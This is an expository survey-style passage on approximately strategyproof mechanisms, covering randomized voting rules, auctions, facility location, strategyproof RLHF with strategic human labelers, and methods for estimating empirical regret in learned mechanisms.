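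Birrell and Pass measure a voter's gain in expected utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and allow it to be at most ε. Deterministic rules can't take advantage of this slack, because a single vote sometimes changes the winner, and the voter may care a great deal about the change. Birrell and Pass therefore add randomness to an ordinary rule such as plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first-choice votes:

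1. For each candidate j, find d(j), the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for j to win. For the actual winner it is zero.
2. Give j a weight of 1 − ξd(j), or zero if this is negative. With k candidates, ξ = ε/(k(k + 1 + ε)).
3. Elect a candidate at random, with probability proportional to weight.

Changing one ballot changes each d(j) by at most 1 and each positive weight by at most ξ. Birrell and Pass show that no candidate's probability then changes by more than ε/k, so no voter can gain more than ε.

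With three candidates and ε = 0.001, a candidate has no chance if winning would require changing more than about 12,000 ballots. Birrell and Pass argue that in an election with 100 million voters, this number is well within the usual counting errors. But a narrow loser may well be elected. A runner-up who trails by 6,000 votes needs about 3,000 ballots to change, which gives them a weight of 0.75 and, if the third candidate is far behind, a 43% chance of winning.

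Some inaccuracy of this kind is unavoidable. Birrell and Pass proved that, with three candidates and ε = 0.05, no ε-strategyproof rule can elect the plurality winner with probability 0.7 or more on every profile.

The gain from misreporting that a planner must allow, ε, depends on the number of voters. In a town with 10,000 voters, setting ε to 0.001 would give every candidate a chance of winning, including one with no votes. To exclude candidates who could win only if more than 1% of the ballots changed, the planner would have to set ε at about 0.12. A voter could then gain up to 12% of the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes, which is hard to call negligible.

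If ε is below 1/(nk³), where n is the number of voters, the slack allows no new rules, because only Gibbard's lotteries qualify. To prove this, Birrell and Pass take any rule with so little slack and mix in, with small probability, a rule that picks a random voter and favours the candidates that voter ranked highly. With the added rule, a voter who lies loses at least ε on average, which cancels anything the lie could gain. The mixture is therefore exactly strategyproof, so it must be one of Gibbard's lotteries, and hence so must the original rule. In Schummer's model any positive slack makes new rules possible, but his voters report how strongly they prefer one outcome to another, whereas voters in Birrell and Pass's model only rank the candidates.

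Protecting against collusion requires much more randomness. To keep the combined gain of ten colluding voters below 0.001, the same construction has to give some chance of winning to candidates who would otherwise need as many as 1.2 million ballots to change.

### When every report is nearly optimal

The voting rule limits gains by giving each voter very little influence, an approach related to differential privacy. A mechanism is ε-differentially private if changing one person's report changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and ε is at most 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by lying. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (2013) notes that this approach works in very general settings without payments and gives some protection against collusion.

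Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, object that such a mechanism makes every report, truthful or not, nearly optimal. Someone who reports at random loses almost nothing, so the planner must rely on people finding the truth easiest or most comfortable to report. Nissim and colleagues add that lying can even be a dominant strategy under these mechanisms and can leave the planner with a worse outcome.

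The remedy combines two mechanisms, and one application is placing facilities on a line. Most of the time, the planner chooses a placement at random, with probabilities that fall exponentially as the social cost rises. Occasionally, the planner ignores the reports when choosing where to build, but makes each person use the facility that is best for the peak they reported, so a person who lied may have to use a worse one. Suppose a person gains at most 0.002 by lying under the first mechanism and loses at least 0.1 on average by lying under the second. If the planner uses the second 2% of the time, telling the truth is strictly best.

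The combined rule is exactly strategyproof, and its average distance exceeds the optimum by an amount that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of people. For a thousand people, n^(−1/3) is 0.1, a large distance on a line of length 1, so the guarantee is useful mainly for very large populations. The planner must also control which facility each person uses, which is realistic for schools but not for libraries.

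### Simpler rules and balanced budgets

Lubin and Parkes's survey also gives practical reasons for tolerating some gain from misreporting. A strategyproof mechanism can be hard to explain, may require people to report their preferences in full detail, and in some problems would lose money. Some school systems let families rank only a limited number of schools, which makes an otherwise strategyproof procedure open to manipulation. Neither the US Treasury's uniform-price auctions nor search engines' advertising auctions are strategyproof.

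Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for goods A and B together. One seller has A, another has B, and neither has any use for what they own. A second buyer would pay $50 for the pair, a second seller of A would accept $60, and a second seller of B would accept $20. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, the first buyer pays $50, which is what the pair is worth to the second buyer. The first sellers of A and B receive $60 and $20, which is what it would cost to replace them. Nobody can gain by lying, but the organizer collects $50 and pays out $80.

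In 2001 Parkes and colleagues proposed a payment rule, called Threshold, that balances the budget while making the largest regret as small as possible. A trader's regret is their VCG profit minus the profit they actually receive. The rule cuts every trader's VCG profit by the same amount, just enough to balance the budget, but never takes a profit below zero. Here a cut of $10 each is enough. The Small rule instead pays VCG profits in full, starting with the smallest, until the money runs out.

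| | VCG | Threshold | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | $50 | $60 | $50 |
| Seller of A receives | $60 | $50 | $30 |
| Seller of B receives | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| Organizer's balance | −$30 | $0 | $0 |
| Largest possible gain from lying | $0 | $10 | $30 |

Nobody can gain more than $10 under Threshold, but minimizing the largest regret doesn't necessarily lead to the most honest bids. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions*, simulated three kinds of exchange and searched for equilibria in which traders shade their bids, understating what they would pay or overstating what they would accept. When all traders shaded by the same percentage, that percentage was 11% to 29% under Threshold and at most 0.3% under Small. When the percentage could differ between traders with low, medium and high valuations, Threshold achieved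 81% to 94% of the possible gains from trade, and Small achieved almost all of them.

Small does better because most traders have nothing to gain from lying under it, and the rest run a serious risk of losing a profitable trade if they lie. Under Threshold, a trader whose lie fails loses less. The simulated traders pursue every available gain, so the result doesn't refute the premise that people ignore small ones. Lubin and Parkes regard worst-case regret as a meaningful measure when it is smaller than the cost of working out how to manipulate. For larger gains, however, it is a poor guide to how much people will lie.

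### A bound for auctions

Tolerating a small gain from misreporting can also save computation. Kothari, Parkes and Suri (2004), in *Approximately-Strategyproof and Tractable Multi-Unit Auctions*, consider a seller with many identical units. Buyers may offer different unit prices for different quantities and set a minimum purchase. Finding the most valuable allocation is a version of the knapsack problem, for which no known algorithm is fast on every large instance. VCG payments make truth-telling optimal if the auctioneer finds the best allocation, but an approximate solution can give bidders a reason to lie.

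Kothari and colleagues' algorithm finds an allocation worth at least V/(1 + ε), where V is the total surplus from the best allocation. To see how much a bidder can gain by lying, write the bidder's profit under VCG payments as

(own true value + others' reported values) − a term that doesn't depend on the bidder's own bid.

If the bidder is honest, the part in brackets is at least V/(1 + ε). No lie can raise it above V. The most a bidder can gain is therefore

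V − V/(1 + ε) = εV/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01 and a total surplus of $1,000,000, no bidder can gain more than about $9,901.

This bound is under 1% of the total surplus, but it may be large for one bidder. If a bidder would earn $5,000 in the exact VCG auction, the bound is almost twice that profit. To reduce it to $50, or 1% of the profit, the auctioneer would need ε = 0.00005. The algorithm's running time is proportional to n³/ε for n bidders, so it would take 200 times as long.

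Kothari and colleagues justify truthful bidding formally by assuming that bidders are indifferent between payments within the bound. That is hard to believe of a company that could make another $9,901. Their practical argument is better. To gain the full amount, a bidder has to know the other bids and find a false bid that leads the algorithm to a better allocation than it would find with a truthful one. A bidder without good information about the other bids can expect to gain little.

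Later work weakened the computational argument for slack but didn't eliminate it. In *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan found an exactly truthful mechanism that runs in polynomial time and gets as close to the optimum as the designer likes. It finds the best allocation in a suitable subset and charges VCG payments. But its running time may grow very quickly as the permitted error shrinks. They also showed that avoiding this growth is NP-hard for truthful mechanisms, at least those with VCG payments. Kothari and colleagues avoid it, for their type of bids, by giving up exact truthfulness.

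### If people lie anyway

Limiting how much a liar can gain doesn't limit the harm to others, as the cost-minimizing rule for facilities showed. Kothari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not bounded the effect of manipulation on their auction's efficiency.

The simplest argument for tolerating a small gain is that nobody lies if ε is below the cost of lying. A planner who has misjudged that cost can't rely on this, but some rules that allow a small gain offer further protection. Kothari and colleagues point out that VCG payments are partly self-correcting. A lie is profitable only if it increases the sum of the bidder's true value and the others' reported values. If the others are honest, that sum is the true total surplus, so a profitable lie makes the allocation more efficient. The argument is weaker when several bidders lie, because each is then responding to false reports. It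 also doesn't apply to facility location without payments, where a liar doesn't compensate the people who end up further away.

Birrell and Pass's voting rule also limits the damage from lying. With three candidates and ε = 0.001, the rule always elects someone who could have won if about 12,000 of the submitted ballots had been different. Each liar adds at most one ballot to this error, so if a thousand voters lie, the winner could still have won with about 13,000 changes to the honest ballots. The rule that builds a facility at the average report is less robust, as the earlier example with thirty liars showed.

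Lubin and Parkes's survey describes a stricter standard, under which no strategyproof rule should do better than the rule with slack when everyone pursues their own interest, and the rule with slack should do better than every strategyproof rule when some people are honest anyway. The survey cites a 2010 mechanism by Zou, Gujar and Parkes for assigning items without payments as people arrive over time. If everyone is strategic, the mechanism does as well as serial dictatorship, a strategyproof rule under which people choose in turn, and if some are honest, it does better. A planner who adopts such a rule loses nothing in total by allowing slack, but the survey notes that the rule is unfair to people who tell the truth against their own interest.

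## How much a given slack can save in theory

A planner who can use lotteries can lower the social cost with even a very small slack, unless the best strategyproof rule is already optimal. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the problem.

### Mixing two rules at random

Suppose rule A has a low social cost but a worst-case regret of r, and rule B is strategyproof but has a higher social cost. The planner collects the reports, then runs A with probability p and B otherwise. Everyone reports before knowing which rule will run. A lie gains at most r under A and nothing under B, so on average it gains at most pr. On every profile, the expected social cost is the weighted average of the two rules' social costs.

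For the earlier peaks 0, 0, 0.45 and 1, the cost-minimizing rule has a social cost of 0.45, and the person at 0.45 can gain 0.40 by reporting 0.5. Proportional, the strategyproof lottery described earlier, has an expected social cost of 0.548. If the planner uses the cost-minimizing rule one time in ten and Proportional otherwise, the expected social cost is 0.538 and this person can gain at most 0.04. Reporting 0.5 gains them only 0.022, because the same lie raises their expected cost under Proportional by 0.020. But if the third peak is just below 0.5, a very small lie is enough to move the facility. That lie barely raises the person's expected cost under Proportional, so the gain is close to the full pr.

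Now let e(ε) be the smallest worst-case excess over the optimal social cost that any randomized rule can achieve with regret at most ε. Mixing a rule that achieves e(ε₁) with one that achieves e(ε₂) shows that

e(pε₁ + (1 − p)ε₂) ≤ p·e(ε₁) + (1 − p)·e(ε₂).

So e is convex. It also never increases, since a larger slack permits every rule that a smaller one does. The first 0.01 of slack therefore saves at least as much as the next 0.01.

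The saving this argument guarantees can be very small. On the interval [0, 1] nobody can gain more than 1, so a slack of 0.01 removes at least 1% of the worst-case excess. To save more, the planner needs a rule designed for a small slack. Convexity also implies that if a little slack saves hardly anything, more slack won't save at a better rate.

The argument doesn't cover deterministic rules, because the planner needs a lottery to mix rules A and B. It also fails for multiplicative bounds. If a person's cost under rule B is zero whether or not they lie, all of their expected cost comes from rule A. A lie that halves their cost under A then halves their expected cost under the mixture, however rarely the planner uses A.

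### The frontier in small elections

Mennle and Seuken trace the whole tradeoff curve between manipulability and deficit for elections in which voters rank the alternatives and a lottery may decide the winner. A rule's manipulability is the smallest ε for which it is ε-strategyproof when utilities lie between 0 and 1. Its deficit is the most it can fall short of a chosen goal.

A ranking doesn't show how strongly a voter prefers one alternative to another, so the limit on gains has to hold for infinitely many utility functions. Mennle and Seuken reduce this to a finite check. A rule is ε-strategyproof exactly when, for every r, no lie can raise a voter's chance of getting one of their r favourite alternatives by more than ε. The check suffices because every utility function is a weighted average of ones that value the top r alternatives at 1 and the rest at 0.

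These conditions are linear in the probabilities, so a linear program can find the rule with the lowest deficit for any given ε. With three voters and three alternatives there are 216 profiles, and the program sets three probabilities for each. The lowest deficit, plotted against ε, is a convex curve made of finitely many straight pieces. Along each piece, the best rules are mixtures of the best rules at its two ends.

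Suppose the goal is to elect the alternative that the most voters rank first. With three voters and three alternatives, the best strategyproof rule is random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly drawn voter. If two voters favour X and one favours Y, electing X would satisfy two thirds of the voters, while random dictatorship satisfies five ninths on average, so its deficit is 1/9. Plurality with random tie-breaking has no deficit, but it needs a slack of 1/3. No rule does better than a mixture of these two rules, so the frontier between them is a straight line, and every 0.01 of slack removes 3% of the original deficit.

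The result is different if the goal is to elect the alternative that the fewest voters rank last. The best strategyproof rule draws two alternatives at random and elects the one that the majority prefers, with a deficit of 2/9. Removing the deficit completely requires a slack of 1/2. Mixing the strategyproof rule with a rule that has no deficit would remove 2% of the 2/9 deficit for every 0.01 of slack. However, the frontier bends at slacks of 1/21 and 1/12, and rules designed for those values have smaller deficits than the mixture, which has a deficit of 0.185 at a slack of 1/12.

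Mennle and Seuken computed frontiers for up to 18 voters with three alternatives. As the number of voters grows, the frontier drops more steeply near zero slack and approaches an L shape, in which a very small slack removes nearly all of the deficit. They conjecture that this trend continues for larger electorates.

Mixing also lets the planner treat voters equally without raising the manipulability or the deficit, as long as the goal itself doesn't favour particular voters. If a rule gives one voter a special role, the planner can assign the roles at random.

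### A facility nobody wants

The full trade-off is also known for one problem of placing a facility that people want far away, such as a rubbish tip. In *Parameterization of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in the Obnoxious Facility Game*, Oomine, Shurbevski and Nagamochi (2017) measure a person's benefit by their distance from the facility, and the planner wants the highest total benefit. On a street from 0 to 1, the best site is always one of the two ends, so the rules they study choose between 0 and 1.

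If a person can multiply their benefit by at most λ by lying, the best ratio of the highest possible total benefit to the total benefit the rule achieves is 1 + 2/λ when the number of people is even. When the number is odd, the ratio is at most this and can be only slightly lower. Nor can any group lie in a way that multiplies every member's benefit by more than λ.

The case λ = 4 shows where the formula comes from. A person at 0.1 is nine times as far from 1 as from 0. If some report from the left fifth of the street could move the tip from 0 to 1, this person could gain more than the permitted factor by lying. So the rule may count the people in the left fifth, and likewise in the right fifth, but it can't use their exact positions. In the middle, nobody's distances to the two ends differ by more than a factor of 4, so the rule may use exact positions.

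Suppose half the people live just inside the left fifth, near 0.2, and the other half live at 1. For each pair of people, one from each group, a tip at 0 gives a total distance of about 1.2 and a tip at 1 gives about 0.8. In the mirror image, half live at 0 and half near 0.8, so the better site is 1. The counts are the same in both cases, so the rule must choose the same site, and in one case the ratio is about 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. A simple rule keeps the ratio to at most 1.5 on every profile. It treats everyone in the left fifth as living at 0 and everyone in the right fifth as living at 1, then picks the site with the greater total distance.

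| Permitted factor λ | Parts of the street where the rule may only count people | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strategyproof) | everywhere | 3 |
| 1.1 | 0 to 0.476 and 0.524 to 1 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.333 and 0.667 to 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.2 and 0.8 to 1 | 1.5 |

Slack helps in this problem, but a large reduction in the ratio requires allowing large gains from lying, such as letting people double their distance from the tip. Allowing a 10% gain lowers the ratio only from 3 to 2.82.

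### Two facilities on a line

With two facilities that people want nearby, the ratio of any deterministic rule on the line must still grow in proportion to n, whatever constant multiplicative slack the planner permits. Fullerton and colleagues show this by extending a proof for strategyproof rules that Lu, Sun and colleagues gave in *Asymptotically Optimal Strategy-Proof Mechanisms for Two-Facility Games* (2010).

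Removing the sudden jumps of the cost-minimizing rule is not enough to limit what a person can gain by lying. Fullerton and colleagues describe a rule, M₂, that moves the facilities smoothly as the reports change. Its left facility starts at the leftmost report and moves right until the total distance back to the people it has passed equals the optimal social cost. The right facility does the same from the other end, and neither goes past the average report. The social cost is at most three times the optimum, but a lie can still reduce a person's cost to zero.

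Suppose ninety-eight people are at 0, one is at 0.3 and one is at 0.55. The optimal cost is 0.25, and M₂ puts its right facility at 0.3, which leaves the last person 0.25 away. If this person reports 0.85, the optimal cost for the reports rises to 0.3. M₂ then puts the right facility 0.3 to the left of 0.85, at 0.55, which is this person's true location.

To prevent this, Fullerton and colleagues allow the facilities to be off the line, while the people stay on it. Their mechanism M₃ first finds the optimal locations σ₁ and σ₂ on the line, the optimal social cost C, and the numbers n₁ and n₂ of people who use each facility. It then builds at

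(σ₁, C/n₁) and (σ₂, C/n₂),

where the second coordinate is the height above the line. A person at x who uses facility j has a cost of |x − σⱼ| + C/nⱼ. Lifting the facilities adds C/n₁ for each of n₁ people and C/n₂ for each of n₂ people, or 2C in total, so the social cost is at most 3C.

With peaks 0, 0, 0.49 and 1, the optimal cost is 0.49. Three people use the facility at 0, which has a height of 0.163, and the person at 1 uses a facility with a height of 0.49. The person at 0.49 has a cost of 0.653. Reporting 0.5 instead puts a facility at 0.5 with a height of 0.25, which lowers their cost to 0.26. The lie reduces their cost by a factor of 2.5, compared with a factor of 49 under the cost-minimizing rule.

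No lie can reduce anyone's cost by a factor of more than 3/(2 − √3), or about 11.2. Suppose a person has cost d when honest, and a lie brings a facility to within a small fraction of d. Consider the people who use that facility after the lie:

1. Some of them live close to it, and therefore close to the liar. They also had costs of nearly d when everyone was honest. Since the total was at most 3C, the optimal cost C must have been large if there are many such people.
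2. The others live further from the new facility, so they add to the optimal cost for the reported peaks.
3. In both cases, the optimal cost for the reports is at least a fixed fraction of d for each user of the facility. The height of the facility is this optimal cost divided by the number of users, so it is also at least that fraction of d, and the liar can't get closer.

People actually incur the extra cost. Fullerton and colleagues compare the technique to "money burning", where a planner deliberately wastes something to discourage manipulation. A planner without a spare dimension could perhaps impose a waiting time at each facility instead.

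M₃ has a much better ratio than two extremes when there are many people, because its ratio is 3 however large n is. Its advantage in ratio over exactly strategyproof lotteries is much smaller. The best mixture that Jia studied is one such lottery, and it has a ratio of about 3.519 and keeps the facilities on the line. On the earlier profile with peaks 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, M₃ has a social cost of 1.5, the same as two extremes, while Ma and Peng's lottery has an expected cost of 0.69. The case for M₃ therefore depends on a planner who can't use lotteries but can make facilities less convenient.

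Facility locations can still jump under M₃. A second mechanism, M₄, lifts the facilities of M₂ instead. Under M₄, anyone can gain by at most a constant factor, and the locations also move by at most a constant times the change in the reports. Its proven ratio is 15.

### When only some sites are available

An additive slack can arise when the planner can't build everywhere. *Approximately Strategy-proof Mechanisms for (Constrained) Facility Location* (Sui and Boutilier, 2015) studies planners who must choose from a fixed list of sites, possibly in two or more dimensions. Reasonable rules then usually can't be exactly strategyproof. The paper's closest-candidate mechanisms first choose tentative locations without regard to the list, using a strategyproof rule such as the median of the reports in each coordinate. They then select the nearest permitted sites.

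If every tentative location is within δ of a permitted site, nobody can gain more than 2δ by lying. Lying doesn't improve the tentative location for the liar, and moving to a permitted site can make the honest outcome at most δ worse for them and the outcome after a lie at most δ better. In a town with a permitted site within 100 metres of every point, a liar can save at most 200 metres. The restriction also adds at most 100 metres to anyone's journey, so a denser list of sites reduces both the slack and the extra cost.

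The bound applies to individuals, but Sui and Boutilier show that no fixed additive bound holds for groups in a plane, even when the planner can build anywhere. Suppose half the residents live 1 km east of a crossroads and half live 1 km north of it. A coordinate-wise median that breaks ties downwards puts the facility at the crossroads, 1 km from everybody. If everyone reports the point halfway between the two groups, the facility goes there and each person saves about 0.29 km. If these distances were ten times as long, each person would save ten times as much. This misreport benefits everyone, so the planner might not object to it.

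Sui and Boutilier also tested their mechanisms on electoral and geographic data. The gains from lying and the effects on social welfare were much smaller than the worst-case bounds.

### Large populations

Additive slack is most useful when there are many people, because each report then needs to have only a little influence. The exponential mechanism, which Nissim and colleagues use as the main part of their construction, shows how much a planner can achieve. Let S be a finite set of possible placements and C(s) the total distance that people would travel under placement s, according to their reports. The mechanism chooses s with probability proportional to

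exp(−εC(s)/2).

If one person on [0, 1] changes their report, C(s) changes by at most 1 for every s. Each weight then changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of the weights, so the probability of any placement changes by a factor of at most e^ε. Let a person's utility be 1 minus their distance from the nearest facility. If the expected utility is U when they are honest, it is at most e^ε·U when they lie. Since U is at most 1, the gain is at most

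e^ε − 1,

which is 0.051 for ε = 0.05.

The excess cost takes one more step. A placement whose average cost per person is t above the optimum has a weight at most e^(−εnt/2) times that of the best placement. There are |S| placements in all, so the probability of an excess greater than t is at most |S|e^(−εnt/2). It is also at most 1, of course. Adding up the smaller of these two limits over all t gives an expected excess of at most

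2(ln|S| + 1)/(εn).

This is tighter than the bound that Nissim and colleagues state, although it follows from the same inequality.

With two facilities on a grid of 101 points, there are 101² ordered placements. For ε = 0.05, the bound on the excess is 0.41 with 1,000 people and 0.004 with 100,000. The first figure is useless. A planner who ignores the reports and builds at 0.25 and 0.75 is exactly strategyproof, and nobody ever has to travel more than 0.25. The second figure is a real improvement on that fixed placement. (If peaks can fall between grid points, the grid itself adds up to 0.005 per person. A finer grid reduces this and raises the bound only slightly, since |S| enters through its logarithm.)

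Tightening one bound loosens the other, and halving ε doubles the possible excess. With two facilities, the planner needs about 41,000 people to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 if ε is 0.05, and about 205,000 if ε is 0.01.

Whether the exponential mechanism beats exact rules also depends on how one measures the loss. *Truthful Facility Location with Additive Errors* (Golomb and Tzamos, 2017) evaluates truthful rules on [0, 1] by their worst-case additive error rather than by a ratio. Placing the facilities at 0.25 and 0.75 gives an additive error of at most 0.25 per person, but an infinite ratio, since everybody might live at 0 and the optimal average distance would then be zero. The exponential mechanism also has a good additive guarantee and a poor ratio. With 100,000 people, its guarantee is better than the one from Jia's ratio of 3.519 only if the optimal average distance is above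 about 0.0016. If people live in two very tight clusters, the exact lottery has the better guarantee.

The slack reduces social cost more when there are four or more facilities. The best known ratio for an exactly strategyproof rule is n, and a fixed placement of four facilities has an additive error of up to 0.125. With 100,000 people and ε = 0.05, the exponential mechanism's excess is at most 0.008. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* explains that if the planner can also control which facility each person uses, an occasional penalty for lying can make the mechanism exactly truthful.

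Azevedo and Budish's strategyproofness in the large also relies on population size, but it averages the gain from lying over the other people's reports, treated as independent draws from a distribution. A single report changes the placement only if two placements have almost the same total cost, and such near ties are rare in a large random population. The cost-minimizing rule on a grid can therefore meet this standard without added randomness, even though it fails on the worst profiles. Mennle and Seuken note that the concept is unsuitable for an exact analysis of a finite population, which is what a planner with 500 residents needs.

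### Learning from human feedback

Two recent studies apply these ideas to systems that learn people's preferences from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, labelers see pairs of outputs and say which they prefer. An algorithm then trains the model to produce outputs that they would rate highly. If labelers disagree, one may misreport to pull the model towards their own views.

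In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that when a planner wants to maximize the average reward of k labelers, a strategyproof algorithm can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible average. Their proof turns an election into a feedback problem, so a strategyproof algorithm would also be a strategyproof voting rule. Such a rule must follow a single voter or choose between two fixed options. For example, suppose each of ten labelers gets a reward of 1 from a different answer that gives the other nine 0, and an eleventh answer gives all ten nearly 1. Following any one labeler gives an average reward of 0.1, while the eleventh answer gives nearly 1.

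Ignoring incentives can be just as bad. Under an existing method called Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeler can reduce the average reward almost to zero by pretending to care a great deal about a feature of the outputs that nobody cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. It assumes that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and works as follows:

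1. Estimate each labeler's weights from their n comparisons by maximum likelihood, and form a set of weights that are plausible given the data.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across labelers, for every combination of plausible weights.
3. Choose the policy (the model's way of responding) whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The method also assumes that the planner can adjust the average level of each feature independently of the others. The problem then splits into d separate choices, and using the median deters misreporting in each, much as it does with one facility. A labeler who wants more of some feature already gets it if the median weight is positive. If the median is negative, their own weight is above it, and exaggerating that weight changes nothing. With perfectly known weights the method would be strategyproof, so any gain from lying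 comes from errors in estimating them. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on the gain is proportional to κ√(d/n), where κ is larger if the comparisons cover some possible policies poorly.

The shortfall in average reward is guaranteed to be at most of the order of √(d/k) + κ*k√(d/n), again ignoring logarithms, where κ* measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. The second term grows with the number of labelers k, so doubling k requires four times as many comparisons from each labeler to keep the term constant. Using the median can also lower the average reward. For example, if three labelers give a feature weights of 0.1, 0.1 and −1, the median is positive but the average is negative. The method can approach the best policy only if the median and the average lead to the same choices in a large group.

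The guarantee rises from 1/k to nearly 1 mainly because the new method assumes that features can be adjusted independently, while the 1/k limit applies when they can't. The small slack results from limited data and does not cause the improvement.

The second study, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026), allows payments. In its setting, an electricity company asks households to shift their heating or cooling to balance the grid. Households can't easily state the cost in dollars, but they can say which of two adjustments they prefer. The company asks each household K such questions, estimates the household's costs from the answers, and uses the estimates to compute VCG allocations and payments.

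With high probability, no household can gain more than ε_K by misreporting, and if all N households are honest, the social cost is at most about Nε_K above the optimum. Both bounds shrink roughly as 1/√K, where K is the number of questions, so asking four times as many questions roughly halves them. Better data therefore reduce both regret and social cost, whereas in most of the problems above a planner has to accept more regret to get a lower social cost.

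Landolt and colleagues simulated a household that overstated or understated its cost parameters, whose true values were between 0.1 and 0.5, by 0.1 or 0.2. After 1,000 questions, the largest gain in any run was 0.03, compared with 0.22 when the company simply paid each household its estimated cost. They tried only these four lies, so the simulation supports the theoretical bound but doesn't show that 0.03 is the most a household could gain. When the company repeats the process over T rounds, the bound on the total gain grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average gain per round falls towards zero.

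### If people lie under the cost-minimizing rule

All these savings assume honest reports. Under the cost-minimizing rule, the damage from lying has a simple bound, however many people lie. Let x be the true peaks, y the reports, and D = |x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ| the total distance between them. Let C(x, s) be the social cost of placement s when the peaks are x.

For any fixed placement, moving a person's peak by some distance changes their cost by at most that distance. So C(x, s) and C(y, s) differ by at most D. Let s* be the best placement for the true peaks, and s′ the one that the rule chooses from the reports. Then

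C(x, s′) ≤ C(y, s′) + D ≤ C(y, s*) + D ≤ C(x, s*) + 2D.

The middle step holds because s′ is the best placement for the reports. Lies that shift the reports by a total distance D therefore raise the true social cost by at most 2D. This bound can't be improved in general, because the earlier example with peaks 0, 0, 0.26 and 1 reaches it. The third person reported 0.5, a shift of 0.24, and the social cost rose by 0.48, twice the shift.

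The same reasoning applies to nearly optimal rules. If a rule's cost is at most E above the optimum for the reports, its true cost is at most E + 2D above the true optimum. Suppose 1% of 100,000 people misreport their peaks by 0.5 on average. Under the exponential mechanism with two facilities and ε = 0.05, these misreports add at most 0.01 per person to the excess of 0.004. If everyone misreports by that much, the bound is 1 per person, which is too large to be informative.

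A limit on regret doesn't limit D, so a small epsilon doesn't guarantee a small loss. In one family of profiles, the lies that gain the least even do the most harm. Let the peaks be 0, 0, x and 1, with x between 0.25 and 0.5, and suppose the third person reports 0.5. The second facility moves from 1 to 0.5, and the person at 1 always loses 0.5. If the third person gains g, the social cost rises by 0.5 − g. A person at 0.49 gains 0.48 and raises the social cost by only 0.02, while a person at 0.26 gains 0.02 and raises it by 0.48. A planner who uses this rule therefore depends heavily on people choosing not to lie for a gain of 0.02.

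## How regret is measured by searching for profitable lies

For some rules, such as building at the average report, a short proof puts an upper limit on the gain from lying. Nobody has such a proof for a typical neural network, so designers estimate its regret by trying lies on a computer and recording the gains. Finding one profitable lie proves that a rule is not strategyproof, but finding none does not prove that it is, because the search may have missed one.

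### The standard estimate

Golowich and colleagues and Thach and colleagues estimate the regret of a facility rule as follows:

1. Draw R profiles from the assumed distribution of peaks.
2. Run the rule on each profile and record everyone's cost when all are honest.
3. For each person, try M misreports one at a time, leaving the other reports unchanged, and compute that person's true cost after each.
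4. Keep the largest reduction in cost, or zero if no lie helped.
5. Average these gains over the R profiles, separately for each person.
6. Report the largest of the averages.

For person i, steps 1 to 5 compute

(1/R) Σⱼ max{0, maxₘ [ c(f(x⁽ʲ⁾), xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) − c(f(rₘ, x₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾), xᵢ⁽ʲ⁾) ]},

where x⁽ʲ⁾ is the j-th profile and rₘ the m-th misreport. The result is an *empirical regret*, an estimate of expected regret. Golowich and colleagues used 2,000 test profiles and 50 misreports per person, which for five people means half a million lies. Thach and colleagues used 1,000 profiles and 10 misreports, or 50,000 lies.

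*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averages regret over the bidders instead of taking the maximum as in step 6. The paper introduced RegretNet, a neural network that decides who wins each item in an auction and what they pay. If one of five bidders can gain 0.005 on average by lying and the others can gain nothing, the maximum regret is 0.005 and the average over bidders is 0.001.

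### Choosing which lies to try

The simplest ways to search for a profitable lie are to try random reports or an evenly spaced grid of reports. A grid's accuracy depends partly on whether it happens to include the best lie. Under the cost-minimizing rule with peaks 0, 0, 0.45 and 1, the third person's best lie is 0.5. A search over 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on includes that lie and finds the full gain of 0.40, while a search over 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on finds a gain of only 0.35. Grids also become too large to search when a report has many parts. In an auction of ten items, ten possible values for each item make ten billion possible bids.

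For auctions, Dütting and colleagues use gradient ascent to search for profitable false bids. They start from an arbitrary false bid and repeatedly adjust it slightly in the direction that raises the bidder's true utility fastest, which they can compute because the network is differentiable. During training, they take 25 such steps for each update of the network and save the resulting bids as starting points for the next pass through the data. In testing, they take 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and keep the most profitable bid.

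Gradient ascent is good at improving a lie that already works, but makes no progress where small changes to the report have no effect. In the example above, a search that starts between 0.5 and 0.9 can move down towards 0.5 and find almost the whole gain. A search that starts anywhere else doesn't move. One random start therefore succeeds 40% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99% of the time. Without gradient ascent, a single random draw comes within 0.01 of the full gain only 1% of the time.

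Golowich and colleagues train their facility networks with a cheaper, pairwise estimate. They draw M′ points β₁, β₂, … at random from [0, 1] and compute

(1/R) Σⱼ max over a and b among the β's of [ c(f(a, x₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾), a) − c(f(b, x₋ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾), a) ].

Each point serves both as a possible true peak and as a possible lie. Running the rule once with person i reporting b gives the facility locations, from which the computer can calculate the cost to a person with any peak. Five runs, one per point, therefore allow 20 comparisons between a peak and a lie. The standard estimate needs 21 runs to test 20 lies because it also runs the rule on the honest report.

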